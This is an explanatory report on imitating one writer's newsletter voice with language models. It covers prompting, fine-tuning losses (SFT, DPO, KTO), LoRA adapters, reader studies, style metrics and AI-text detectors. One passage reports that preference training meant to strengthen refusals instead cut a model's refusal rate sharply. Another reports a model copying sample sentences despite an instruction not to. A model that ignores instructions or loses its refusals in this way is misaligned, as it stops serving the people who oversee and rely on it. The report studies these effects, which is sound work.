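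Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method's preparation needs less than 7% of the computation of comparable fine-tuning. But every token the model then writes takes ten extra passes through it, which would add up over a whole newsletter. Pellow would also need to run an open model herself, because hosted chatbots don't normally let users switch off parts of the network. And a headline is too short to have much rhythm. For now, an ordinary prompt is the better choice for her.

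### A prompt for Pellow's newsletter

The evidence supports a layout with two requests. Nobody has tested this exact combination, and the order of the parts is mostly convention. The drafting request contains:

1. **The job and the readers.** "Draft Joan Pellow's newsletter about repairing an old house. Her readers own old houses too."
2. **About a dozen rules, phrased as things to do, with their order of priority.** "Report the mishap as a fact and end the paragraph on the last thing that happened."
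3. **Five whole passages from back issues.** One might cover a mishap, one a week when nothing broke and one a technical explanation, with an opening and an ending to complete the set.
4. **Three or four failed attempts by the same model.** Each comes with Pellow's version and a sentence about the difference. She should leave these out if the model is small.
5. **This week's notes.** "These are the only facts you may state as facts."
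6. **The task.** "Write 400 to 500 words. Study how the passages are written, draft, check the draft against them, and return only the final text."

Her program and critics then check the draft, and she skips the revision if they find nothing. Otherwise the second request contains the draft, the notes, one or two of her passages, and the faults, quoting the exact words at issue: "'Which tells you something about plumbers' comments on the mishap. End on 'confirmed it'. Keep everything else word for word." One or two rounds are probably enough. When Patel and colleagues used the real text to pick the best of SP-Refine's three drafts, the result was barely better than the last draft.

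Pellow can find out which parts of the prompt help by running the request with the passages alone, with the rules alone and with everything. If the full version is no better than the passages alone, she can leave out the rest. She should use three or four of her ten reserved newsletters for this and keep the others for the final test, because a prompt chosen for its results on one set of newsletters will look better on those than on new ones.

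### Long conversations, competing instructions and model updates

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work that found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the model gives the instructions less weight as other text accumulates.

Models tend to drift towards the usual chatbot manner. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models with assigned personas through 100 turns. The sarcastic personas became less adversarial and the cold ones became warmer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured the internal activity of open models and found that some writing conversations also moved back towards the default assistant. Pellow can avoid most of this by starting a new conversation for each newsletter and sending the revision as a separate request with its own instructions.

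Other instructions can also conflict with the constitution, as when she puts it in the system prompt and then types "make this week's a bit more engaging". Developers may intend system instructions to take priority, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that models don't reliably follow that order and respond more to signs of authority or expertise. It is safer to avoid the conflict by saying which part of the newsletter is dull and what she would rather have there.

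A model update can break a prompt that used to work. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) gave old and new versions of several models the same prompts for grading search results. One new Gemini model was better overall but wrongly graded 5.7% of the items that its predecessor had got right. Updates hurt a prompt built around a detailed rubric more than a simpler one in nearly all the model families. The study tested grading rather than writing, but Pellow's critics also grade, so an update could change what her filter lets through as well as how the drafts sound.

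*Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends running a fixed set of tests on the new version, repairing the prompts that fail and repeating until everything passes. Pellow could use the newsletters that helped her choose the layout, along with a batch of sentences with settled labels to test the critics. She should also collect failed attempts from the new model, since it may not make the same mistakes as the old one.

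## How are the document and the graded sentences used to train a model?

Pellow has to send her prompt with every request, and a model update can make it less effective. Training puts the voice into the model's weights instead. But a training example consists of a request and a reply, and Pellow has a document of rules and a set of graded sentences that don't answer any request.

### From the document to training examples

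Pellow sends the model a request along with the document and some sample passages, then saves only the request and the reply. Training on these examples teaches the model to write the same way without the document. Bai and colleagues did the same with their principles, using them to guide the rewriting of answers but leaving them out of the training examples.

In the earlier made-up example, the full stop after "confirmed it" had a probability of 0.25 with the document and 0.05 without it. If the model trains on replies written with the document, a quarter of them have the full stop, so training pushes the probability towards 0.25. Filtering the replies with a grader can raise that target. If the grader passes 90% of the replies with the full stop and 20% of the others, 60% of the replies that pass have it. The trained model can therefore follow the document more closely than the prompted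 model that wrote its examples, but it also learns the grader's mistakes.

A model learns nothing from a rule that never affects a reply in its training data. If no request leads to a joke that ends on a trade term, Pellow's rule about flaunching won't affect the data. She should write a few requests for each rule, especially the rules for settling conflicts.

Her finished sentences have the opposite problem, since they are replies without requests. *Fine-tuning an LLM to write docs like it's 1995* (2026), a passo.uno blog post about imitating old Microsoft manuals, describes the quick solution of attaching an instruction from a set of templates to each passage. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026), by the machine-learning blogger Rosmine, describes a more laborious method. One model read each finished web article and wrote a request that could have produced it, and another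 outlined the article's facts and quotations. The final request also specified a target length and whether em dashes were allowed.

Pellow needs the more careful version. For "He has his own mug now", the request should include the facts that the roofer promised two days, has stayed three weeks and keeps a mug in the kitchen. If the request is only "write about a roofer", training teaches the model to invent details like the mug. For a sentence from the middle of a piece, she can supply the sentences before it and ask for the next one. The request should also state the length, because otherwise a model trained on single sentences may answer every request with one sentence.

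### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT uses only the good texts. For a request $x$ and a good reply of $n$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it minimises the average surprise per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and all logarithms are natural. Every token has equal weight, although most of the words in "A man came on Friday and confirmed it" could come from any writer, and the full stop is much more characteristic of Pellow's voice than "Friday" is.

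Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, give such tokens more weight. They compute each token's probability with the person's writing samples $s$ in the prompt and again without them, and use the difference as the weight:

$$w_t = \text{clip}\big(\log p_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),\; 0.8,\; 5\big)$$

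The clip function raises any weight below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers any weight above 5 to 5. If Pellow's samples raise the probability of a full stop from 0.05 to 0.25, its weight is ln(0.25/0.05), or about 1.6. "Friday" comes from her notes and is equally likely with or without the samples, so it gets the minimum weight of 0.8 and counts half as much as the full stop. The model recalculates the weights as it trains.

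The researchers tested this on paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the three kinds of text, ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the output shares with the real text, was 11% to 15% higher than with the ordinary loss. Most of the gain came from reviews and posts, and the two Qwen models got slightly worse on abstracts. A model judge's personalisation score for the 14-billion-parameter model's Reddit posts rose from 7.1 to 13.5, still low compared with about 51 for abstracts.

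The writing samples stayed in the prompt during both training and testing, so the method teaches a model to use samples better rather than to store one person's voice in its parameters. Pellow could calculate the training weights with her samples in the prompt and then train without the samples, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Distribution Fine Tuning

In theory, SFT teaches a model how often things happen across a whole collection of texts. If Pellow ends a quarter of her paragraphs on a joke, the SFT loss is lowest for a model that also does so a quarter of the time. This contradicts Rosmine's broader complaint that SFT misses such frequencies because it trains on one text at a time. Real models fall short of the theoretical ideal, and users usually compensate by lowering the temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

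Rosmine trained Qwen3 models on 185,000 web articles and found that lowering the temperature exchanged one fault for another:

| Share of texts with | Human | SFT, temperature 0.7 | SFT, temperature 1.0 | Distribution Fine Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sentences in a row that start with the same word | 17.4% | 53.3% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Non-English characters | 0.1% | 1% | 36.5% | 8.1% |

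Rosmine's alternative, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT), trains the model so that its outputs as a group match the training texts as a group. Rosmine calls the algorithm proprietary and offers to train other people's models with it, but discloses little about the training except that it uses a sequence of LoRA adapters.

The main measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A separate model turns each text into a vector that represents its content, and a function $k$ gives a high value to vectors that lie close together. For human texts $x, x'$ and model texts $y, y'$,

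$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. The result is zero if the two groups have the same distribution. DFT brought the 14-billion-parameter model's score down to 0.018, compared with 0.037 for the best SFT result at any setting. The gap in word frequencies hardly changed, and for the smallest model it grew slightly.

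A model judge preferred the DFT output to the human text 40% of the time, up from about 25% for SFT. The higher score could mean that the writing had become more human or more like a good chatbot's, because the same judge preferred Claude's output to the human text 94% of the time. The detector Pangram classified a sample of 100 DFT outputs as entirely human, which supports the first explanation.

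All of this comes from one person's tests of a method that nobody else can inspect. It also concerns web articles in general, and a single writer has far fewer texts. She can still borrow the idea of checking drafts as a batch as well as one by one. If 40 of 50 drafts end on a joke but only half of her back issues do, the model ends on jokes too often, even if every joke is good.

### Direct preference optimisation

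SFT ignores the nearly good sentences. DPO uses them, with each one paired with its corrected version. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from two assumptions. The first is that every text has a hidden score, and that the chance of someone preferring one text to another depends on the difference between their scores. The second is that the ideal model earns high scores without moving far from a reference model, which is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. For that ideal model $p^*$, the score of a text $y$ is

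$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is hard to calculate, but it depends only on the request, so it cancels when two replies answer the same one. This is why both halves of a preference pair need the same request. The loss that remains for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

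- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. A common value is 0.1.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

Pellow would normally run SFT on her good texts first and use the result as the reference. At the start of DPO the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, it can then change like this:

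| | Change in log-probability, good sentence | Change in log-probability, nearly good sentence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | +5 | −5 | 0.313 |
| Failure | −2 | −12 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the difference is −2 − (−12) = 10, which β scales to 1, and −ln σ(1) is 0.313. The loss has more than halved, exactly as in the row above, although the good sentence is now about a seventh as likely as before. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two sentences' changes in log-probability, so it can fall even when both sentences become less likely.

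### Why near misses invite this failure

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred texts. Pal and colleagues had suggested earlier that year that pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits cause it. The formula shows why Pellow's pairs look risky.

Her good boiler passage and its nearly good version are identical up to "confirmed it", where the good one has a full stop and the other continues with ", which tells you something about plumbers". The shared words have the same probability in both, so they cancel, and the loss is the same whether their probability rises or falls. Training can reduce the loss just by making the extra clause very unlikely. But the model uses the same weights to write the shared words, so they may become less likely as a side effect.

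When training makes one reply less likely, other replies become more likely. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single request with one-word replies. When they trained one to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst case, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Subtracting one word's internal representation from that of a near-synonym removes most of what the two share, and the remainder can point towards a word with a different meaning.

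For longer texts, they proposed a score based on the model's hidden vectors, its internal representation at each token position:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^{+}, H^{-}\rangle - \lVert H^{+}\rVert^2$$

$H^{+}$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred text, $H^{-}$ is the sum over the rejected text, and the angle brackets denote their inner product. In tests on chat data, groups of pairs with higher scores always had more displacement. The number of edits between the texts, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a predictor, didn't predict it. Pellow's pairs may still be prone to displacement, because the score tends to be high when the rejected text is longer, and her nearly good sentences often have an extra clause.

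Displacement can also make a model comply with requests it used to refuse. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often, but in over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. The model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Pellow could create a similar problem by pairing two honest replies about damp plaster that differ only in style. Training might make both less likely and "It will hold" more likely, so she should test the finished model on questions about damp plaster.

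*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair worked as intended, but also raised the probability of similar replies. Across a larger dataset, these side effects could add up to displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability can go to whatever reply was most likely beforehand. For Pellow, that reply might be the chatbot's sentence about a valuable reminder.

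*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the DPO formula itself. The same loss results if the penalty for departing from the reference model covers only the texts in the dataset. With that narrower penalty, the ideal model gives each of those texts at most 37% of its original probability, as long as some reply outside the dataset would score at least as well. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several research groups attribute the problem to pairs of similar replies, though they measure similarity differently.

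### Keeping the good sentence likely

The simplest remedy adds the SFT objective for the preferred text, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

Now a fall of 2 in the good sentence's log-probability adds 2α to the loss. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compare this remedy with two others. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO formula whenever the preferred text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Bounded DPO, which Cho, Oh and colleagues propose, replaces the rejected text's probability with a mixture of its current and original values. This limits how much the model can reduce the loss by making that text less likely.

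The remedies give these values for the failure in the earlier table. Each starts at 0.693, with the added likelihood term measured as the change from its starting value.

| Loss | Setting | Value after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.313 |
| DPO with likelihood term | α = 1 | 2.313 |
| DPO-Positive | penalty weight 10 | 1.313 |
| Bounded DPO | half current, half original | 0.761 |

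All three remedies make the failure raise the loss, but the settings matter. With α = 0.1, the failure would still lower the loss, to 0.513. With α = 1, the likelihood term pushes the good sentence's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the training becomes mostly SFT. Cho, Oh and colleagues also point out that DPO-Positive can still reach its lowest loss by driving the rejected text's probability to zero without making the preferred text more likely.

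Pipano and colleagues change the formula so that β grows as a text's probability falls. If the good sentence's log-probability stays the same, their loss reaches 0.313 once the nearly good sentence's log-probability has dropped by about 1.75, whereas DPO needs a drop of 10. There is then much less to gain from lowering it further. In their tests, the method reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

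Another option is to drop the most similar pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues got better results from this than from adding a likelihood term, but they kept only the least similar 5% of pairs. If Pellow did the same, she would lose nearly all of her near misses.

Small revisions to a model's answers can make better training data than answers written from scratch. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, then trained Llama on the pairs of original and improved answers. These pairs produced the largest gain of the four datasets tested, 7.65 points on a test of knowledge and reasoning. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers from scratch instead, the best gain was 2.45 points.

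The 7.65-point gain from the revised pairs depended on using a loss with separate terms for making the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely. Plain DPO gained only 0.55 points on the same pairs, although the gap was much smaller on a second version of the test (5.95 against 5.05). The original and revised answers shared only about 43% of their wording, so they were much less alike than Pellow's two boiler passages. None of these studies trained on pairs that differ by one clause and then measured a personal voice.

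For a first attempt, Pellow could use α = 1 and mix her near misses with looser pairs, such as her own paragraphs paired with a chatbot's paraphrases of them. During training, she should track the log-probability of good sentences kept out of the training data. If it falls steadily, she should stop, even if the loss looks good.

### Labels without pairs

Many graded sentences have no partner, because Pellow labelled one sentence about slates good and a different one about gutters nearly good. KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works from such labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Writing $r$ for $\log(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, the loss for one text is

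$$\ell = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\,] & \text{if the text is good}\\ \lambda_U\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\,] & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference overall, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two labels. If $z_0$ is zero and both weights are 1, each sentence starts with a loss of 0.5. In the failure case, the good sentence's loss rises to 0.55 and the nearly good one's falls to 0.23. KTO therefore penalizes making the good sentence less likely, but the total loss still falls, so KTO doesn't rule out the failure either.

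The weights compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad texts, $n_D$ and $n_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D/\lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5. If Pellow has 180 good and 120 nearly good sentences, equal weights give a ratio of 1.5. If she adds 1,200 chatbot sentences as further bad examples, $\lambda_D$ should rise to between about 7 and 11 times $\lambda_U$.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. These comparisons mostly used GPT-4 to judge general helpfulness. On one model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples. KTO gives little weight to examples that are very hard for the model to fit, which would limit the damage from Pellow's wrong labels but might also discard her subtlest ones.

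The drawback of using KTO to train a voice is that it lowers the probability of a whole sentence even when most of it is good. "The roofer said two days. He is part of the household now" has one weak phrase, but without the corrected version for comparison, the loss also penalises the opening, which Pellow likes. She should probably keep near misses in pairs for DPO and use plainly bad chatbot sentences as the bad examples for KTO.

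### LoRA adapters and what can go wrong

Any of these losses can train a LoRA adapter instead of the full model. For each weight matrix $W$ that the adapter covers, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

and training changes only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, which limits how complicated the change can be.

The passo.uno experiment used 37 million words of Microsoft manuals from 1977 to 2005, cleaned and cut into 192,456 passages. Training several adapters of rank 8 or 16, for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, took about a day on rented hardware and cost $50 in total. Asked to explain REST, a modern way for programs to communicate over the web, the best adapter wrote something very like a chapter of a Windows 2000 manual. An adapter for a different model produced marketing prose from the same request.

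The author concludes that rank and the number of passes through the data interact, but the evidence is thin. The author used only three test prompts, and the post's two results tables contradict each other about one adapter's answer to one of them. An adapter on a base model clearly failed. It ignored every request and printed hundreds of lines resembling the training text, so Pellow should start from a model that already follows instructions.

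She also has far less text, which makes overfitting more likely. Her 300 sentences contain perhaps 4,000 words, while even a rank-8 adapter has many thousands of adjustable numbers for each matrix it covers. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives every training text a probability of 1, so the model can lower it by memorizing the particular joke about the boiler as well as by learning her habit of stopping before the joke.

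A model is overfitting when its loss keeps falling on the training texts but rises on texts kept out of training. Pellow should measure both losses after each pass and keep the version from before the rise. She can also search new drafts for runs of six or more words that occur in the training set. If her sentence about a man who comes on Friday and confirms something appears in every other draft, the model has memorised it. Fewer passes or a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, may help. In one of Zhang, Lu and colleagues' tests, raising the learning rate tenfold cut the ROUGE-L score of the model trained with the ordinary loss from 0.373 to 0.226.

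Training on a voice can also damage unrelated abilities. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several findings that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and displacement can easily lower their probability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested their trained models on general reading questions, and a Llama model scored 65.0 after ordinary SFT and 79.0 after the weighted version. They don't give the untrained model's score, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, training lowered it.

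Pellow can check this by comparing the model's answers with the adapter on and off, using about fifty ordinary questions on damp, plaster and quantities of slate. A common precaution is to mix some of the original model's replies on unrelated subjects into the training data. Because LoRA doesn't change the original weights, she can load the adapter for the newsletter and switch it off for questions about slate orders. The adapter works only with the model she trained it for, so she would have to train another to use a new model.

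## Does fine-tuning capture a voice better than prompting?

Training an adapter is more work than writing a prompt, so Pellow has little reason to do it unless readers can tell the difference. The main evidence that they can is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which tested imitations of famous authors. Trained readers mostly rejected the imitations by prompted models and mostly preferred those by fine-tuned ones.

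### The reader study

The researchers chose 50 authors, including Alice Munro, Haruki Murakami and Sally Rooney, and hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to imitate them. For each author, the writers received 20 excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed summary of a passage the author had published. They then wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. Three writers imitated each author, and the researchers paired each of these 150 texts with one by a model.

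For the fine-tuning test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained that author's copy to reproduce the excerpt from the description. Each trained copy then wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with the three human imitations of the same author.

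The judges were the 28 writers, who never saw their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. None of them knew which texts came from a model. For stylistic fidelity, the judges read a real passage by the author and chose the closer of two imitations. For quality, they saw only the two imitations and chose the better-written one.

The results are odds ratios. If readers choose the model's text with probability $p$, the odds of choosing it are $p/(1-p)$. Dividing by the odds of choosing the human text gives

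$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 means no preference. Squaring makes the preferences look stronger than they were. Trained readers' ratio of 8.16 for fidelity means they chose the fine-tuned model's text 74% of the time. The table gives each ratio with the share of choices it implies.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
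|---|---|---|
| Trained, fidelity | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General, fidelity | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The trained readers' judgments deserve more weight because they agreed with each other more consistently. When they judged the fidelity of prompted text, their kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.10 for general readers. At those values, two trained readers would agree on about 83% of pairs and two general readers on about 55%, which is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. For the fidelity of fine-tuned text, kappa was 0.54 for trained readers and 0.26 for general readers.

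Fine-tuned models beat the human imitators on fidelity for 29 of the 30 authors. Training a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. These figures exclude the work of making the output publishable.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) followed this up with 131 general readers and the same 28 experts. By majority vote, the experts preferred the human text for fidelity in 72.0% of pairs when the models were prompted, but preferred the model's text in 81.1% after fine-tuning. For quality, they preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs with prompting and the model's text in 62.2% after fine-tuning. The expert agreement figures match those of the first study, so the expert results are probably a recount of the same judgments and add little independent support.

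The reasons readers gave are the more useful part of the follow-up. General readers often favored clear text that was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is known for very long sentences. Experts more often quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's perspective.

### How far the result applies to Pellow

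The study compared prompted and fine-tuned models with human writers, but not directly with each other. For the authors covered by both comparisons, the share of readers who preferred the model's text to the human's on fidelity was a median of 34 percentage points higher with fine-tuning than with prompting. But the prompted texts came from three models, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o. The researchers also used GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips in the fine-tuned passages, and they don't describe doing this for the prompted ones.

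The prompts were weaker than the one Pellow would use. For example, the description of Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's style mentions humour, irony and strong women, which is useful for analysing her work but gives a model little help with writing its next sentence. The prompts also had no graded sentences, failed attempts or revision pass, and the models date from 2024. The ratio of 0.16 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform with a good style constitution.

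The biggest difference between the study and Pellow's case is the amount of text. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no relation between the size of an author's training set and readers' preferences, but one of the smallest sets, Tony Tulathimutte's, contained two books. At the researchers' typical length of 50,000 to 80,000 words per book, that is at least 25 times as many words as Pellow's 300 graded sentences. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as prompting. No model has much prior knowledge of Pellow, but the models in the study had probably already been trained on many of these authors' work, so fine-tuning may have improved an imitation they could already partly produce.

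The summaries also gave each model the events of the passage, so readers were judging the storytelling, not the choice of details. Pellow's joke about the roofer depends on noticing the mug, and both a prompted and a trained model would need her notes to get that detail.

### Measuring stylistic fidelity

Few people can hire 28 writers, so most studies measure fidelity to a voice automatically, with authorship classifiers, model judges, style embeddings or overlap scores such as ROUGE-1.

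A style embedding turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers. Its training pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart, ideally whatever their subject. The similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Researchers need a threshold to judge authorship from the distance between two texts' embeddings. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* set one using Amazon reviews and an embedding called LUAR, defining distance as 1 minus similarity. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, so an imitation passed if it was closer than that to the author's samples.

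*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the measures themselves, checking whether each could identify which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text. In the easiest test, the wrong answer was a different kind of writing, such as a news report instead of a blog. In the second, it was the same kind of writing by another author. In the third, a model wrote both texts, one with a sample of the author's writing in its prompt and one without.

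| Measure | Different kind of writing | Different author | Model text with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, an overlap score | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance, a style embedding | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 15.7% | 26.3% | 41.8% |

The last column is closest to Pellow's situation, and none of its scores is good. GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU there was within the margin of error. Llama scored below 50% partly because it could answer "both" or "none", and when the prompt forced a choice, it did about as well as guessing. The third test is also somewhat unfair because it assumes that the text written with a sample is closer to the author's writing, and there was no right answer if the model ignored the sample.

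ROUGE-1 and StyleDistance each averaged 72.2% accuracy across the three tests, but they gave opposite answers on 35% of the pairs in the second test. Combining weak measures helps because they can disagree even when they are equally accurate. A weighted vote of two overlap scores and two embeddings averaged 78.0%, compared with 73.3% for the best single measure among them. Adding such measures to GPT-4.1 produced no reliable gain. Human annotators also had trouble judging style. Jangra and colleagues report an agreement rate of 64.1% on style, compared with 77.9% on content.

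This is a reason for Pellow to compare two or three measures and read the drafts on which they disagree. Relying on a model judge alone is risky, because the one in *On Slop* nearly always preferred a model's rewrite to the human text.

### Prompted models in 2026

Two tests of newer models used LUAR and seem to contradict each other. In the first, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, six models each received three reviews by one person and wrote a new review on another subject. The share of reviews that passed the threshold was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and zero for the other three. Adding detailed style guidance to the prompt made little difference for most models.

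Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 for two sets of real reviews by the same people. The longer prompt included a firm instruction not to copy, but the reviews still contained 690 matches. The embedding score counted this copying as similarity in style. A good score therefore means little until someone has checked the draft for sentences copied from the samples.

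Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, got a much more favourable result with shorter texts such as apologies, speeches and wedding vows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote new texts of 100 to 200 words from a person's notes and one sample of that person's writing. The new texts' average similarity to a second, hidden sample was 0.649 and 0.643 respectively. Drafts that an older model, o4-mini, wrote without a sample scored 0.498, and two unaided texts by the same person scored 0.701. By this measure, the newer models closed 71% to 75% of the gap between o4-mini's drafts and the person's own writing.

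The two experiments had similar raw scores despite their different conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5's reviews had an average similarity of 0.623 to the samples, and Opus 4.7's letters and speeches had 0.643. But reviews by two different people already have a similarity of about 0.629, so Opus 4.5's reviews were no closer to the samples than another person's would be. Reviews by the same person also resemble each other much more than short texts by the same person do, perhaps because longer texts give the embedding more information. A similarity of 0.64 can therefore be interpreted only against a floor and a ceiling from the same kind of writing. Maier and colleagues supply a ceiling, but their floor is an older model that saw no sample, so some of the improvement may come from using newer models.

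Other results favour training. *HyperStyler* (2026) describes a model trained to rewrite text in the style of authors with few available samples. Human raters chose whether the rewrite or the original text was closer to the target author, and HyperStyler scored 0.61, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.4. A Llama 3.1 baseline came close at 0.59 but preserved less of the meaning. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested also did better with fine-tuning than with five excerpts in a prompt, but the models wrote only titles, headlines and tweets.

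No readers in these tests compared a well-prompted 2026 model with one fine-tuned on the same writer's text. Fine-tuning probably still has an advantage when there is plenty of text, but the size of that advantage over prompting a current model is unknown.

### AI-text detectors

In the reader study, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted texts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. These results don't show that fine-tuned prose matches human prose in every measurable respect.

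Detectors also miss text from models they haven't learned to recognise. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that Pangram classified 66% of GPT 5.4's scientific abstracts as fully human shortly after the model's release, but did much better after an update. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged only one in 5,000 human abstracts, but missed four in five abstracts rewritten by a model called Muse-Glimmer. A copy of GPT-4o trained on a single novelist's work may have been just as unfamiliar to detectors.

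Chakrabarty and colleagues have some evidence that the change was real. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a text's detector score and trained readers' dislike of it before fine-tuning, and 1.3% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning seems to have removed clichés that readers disliked, as well as whatever else the detector picks up.

Even a perfect AI detector wouldn't measure fidelity to a writer's voice, because a newsletter by any other person would pass. A model can also score high on similarity and still be detectable. Claude Opus 4.7 had high similarity scores, but a simple classifier that Maier and colleagues trained on LUAR embeddings ranked a random text from it as more machine-like than a random human text about 95% of the time. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 93%, but text length alone achieved 88%. Pellow can use a detector only as a warning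 that the writing has started to sound like a chatbot.

### Writers as judges of their own style

Pellow may not be able to settle the matter by reading the drafts herself. In the editing study by Baumler and colleagues, participants rated their edited drafts as just as true to their style as texts they had written unaided, but the drafts were still closer to model writing as measured by LUAR.

A person's edited text was also more similar to other people's edited texts than to that person's own unaided writing. People made individual changes, such as "comfortable" for "cozy", but left the same model habits in place. Their ratings rose only weakly with the measured similarity, with a correlation of 0.244, or about 6% of the variation.

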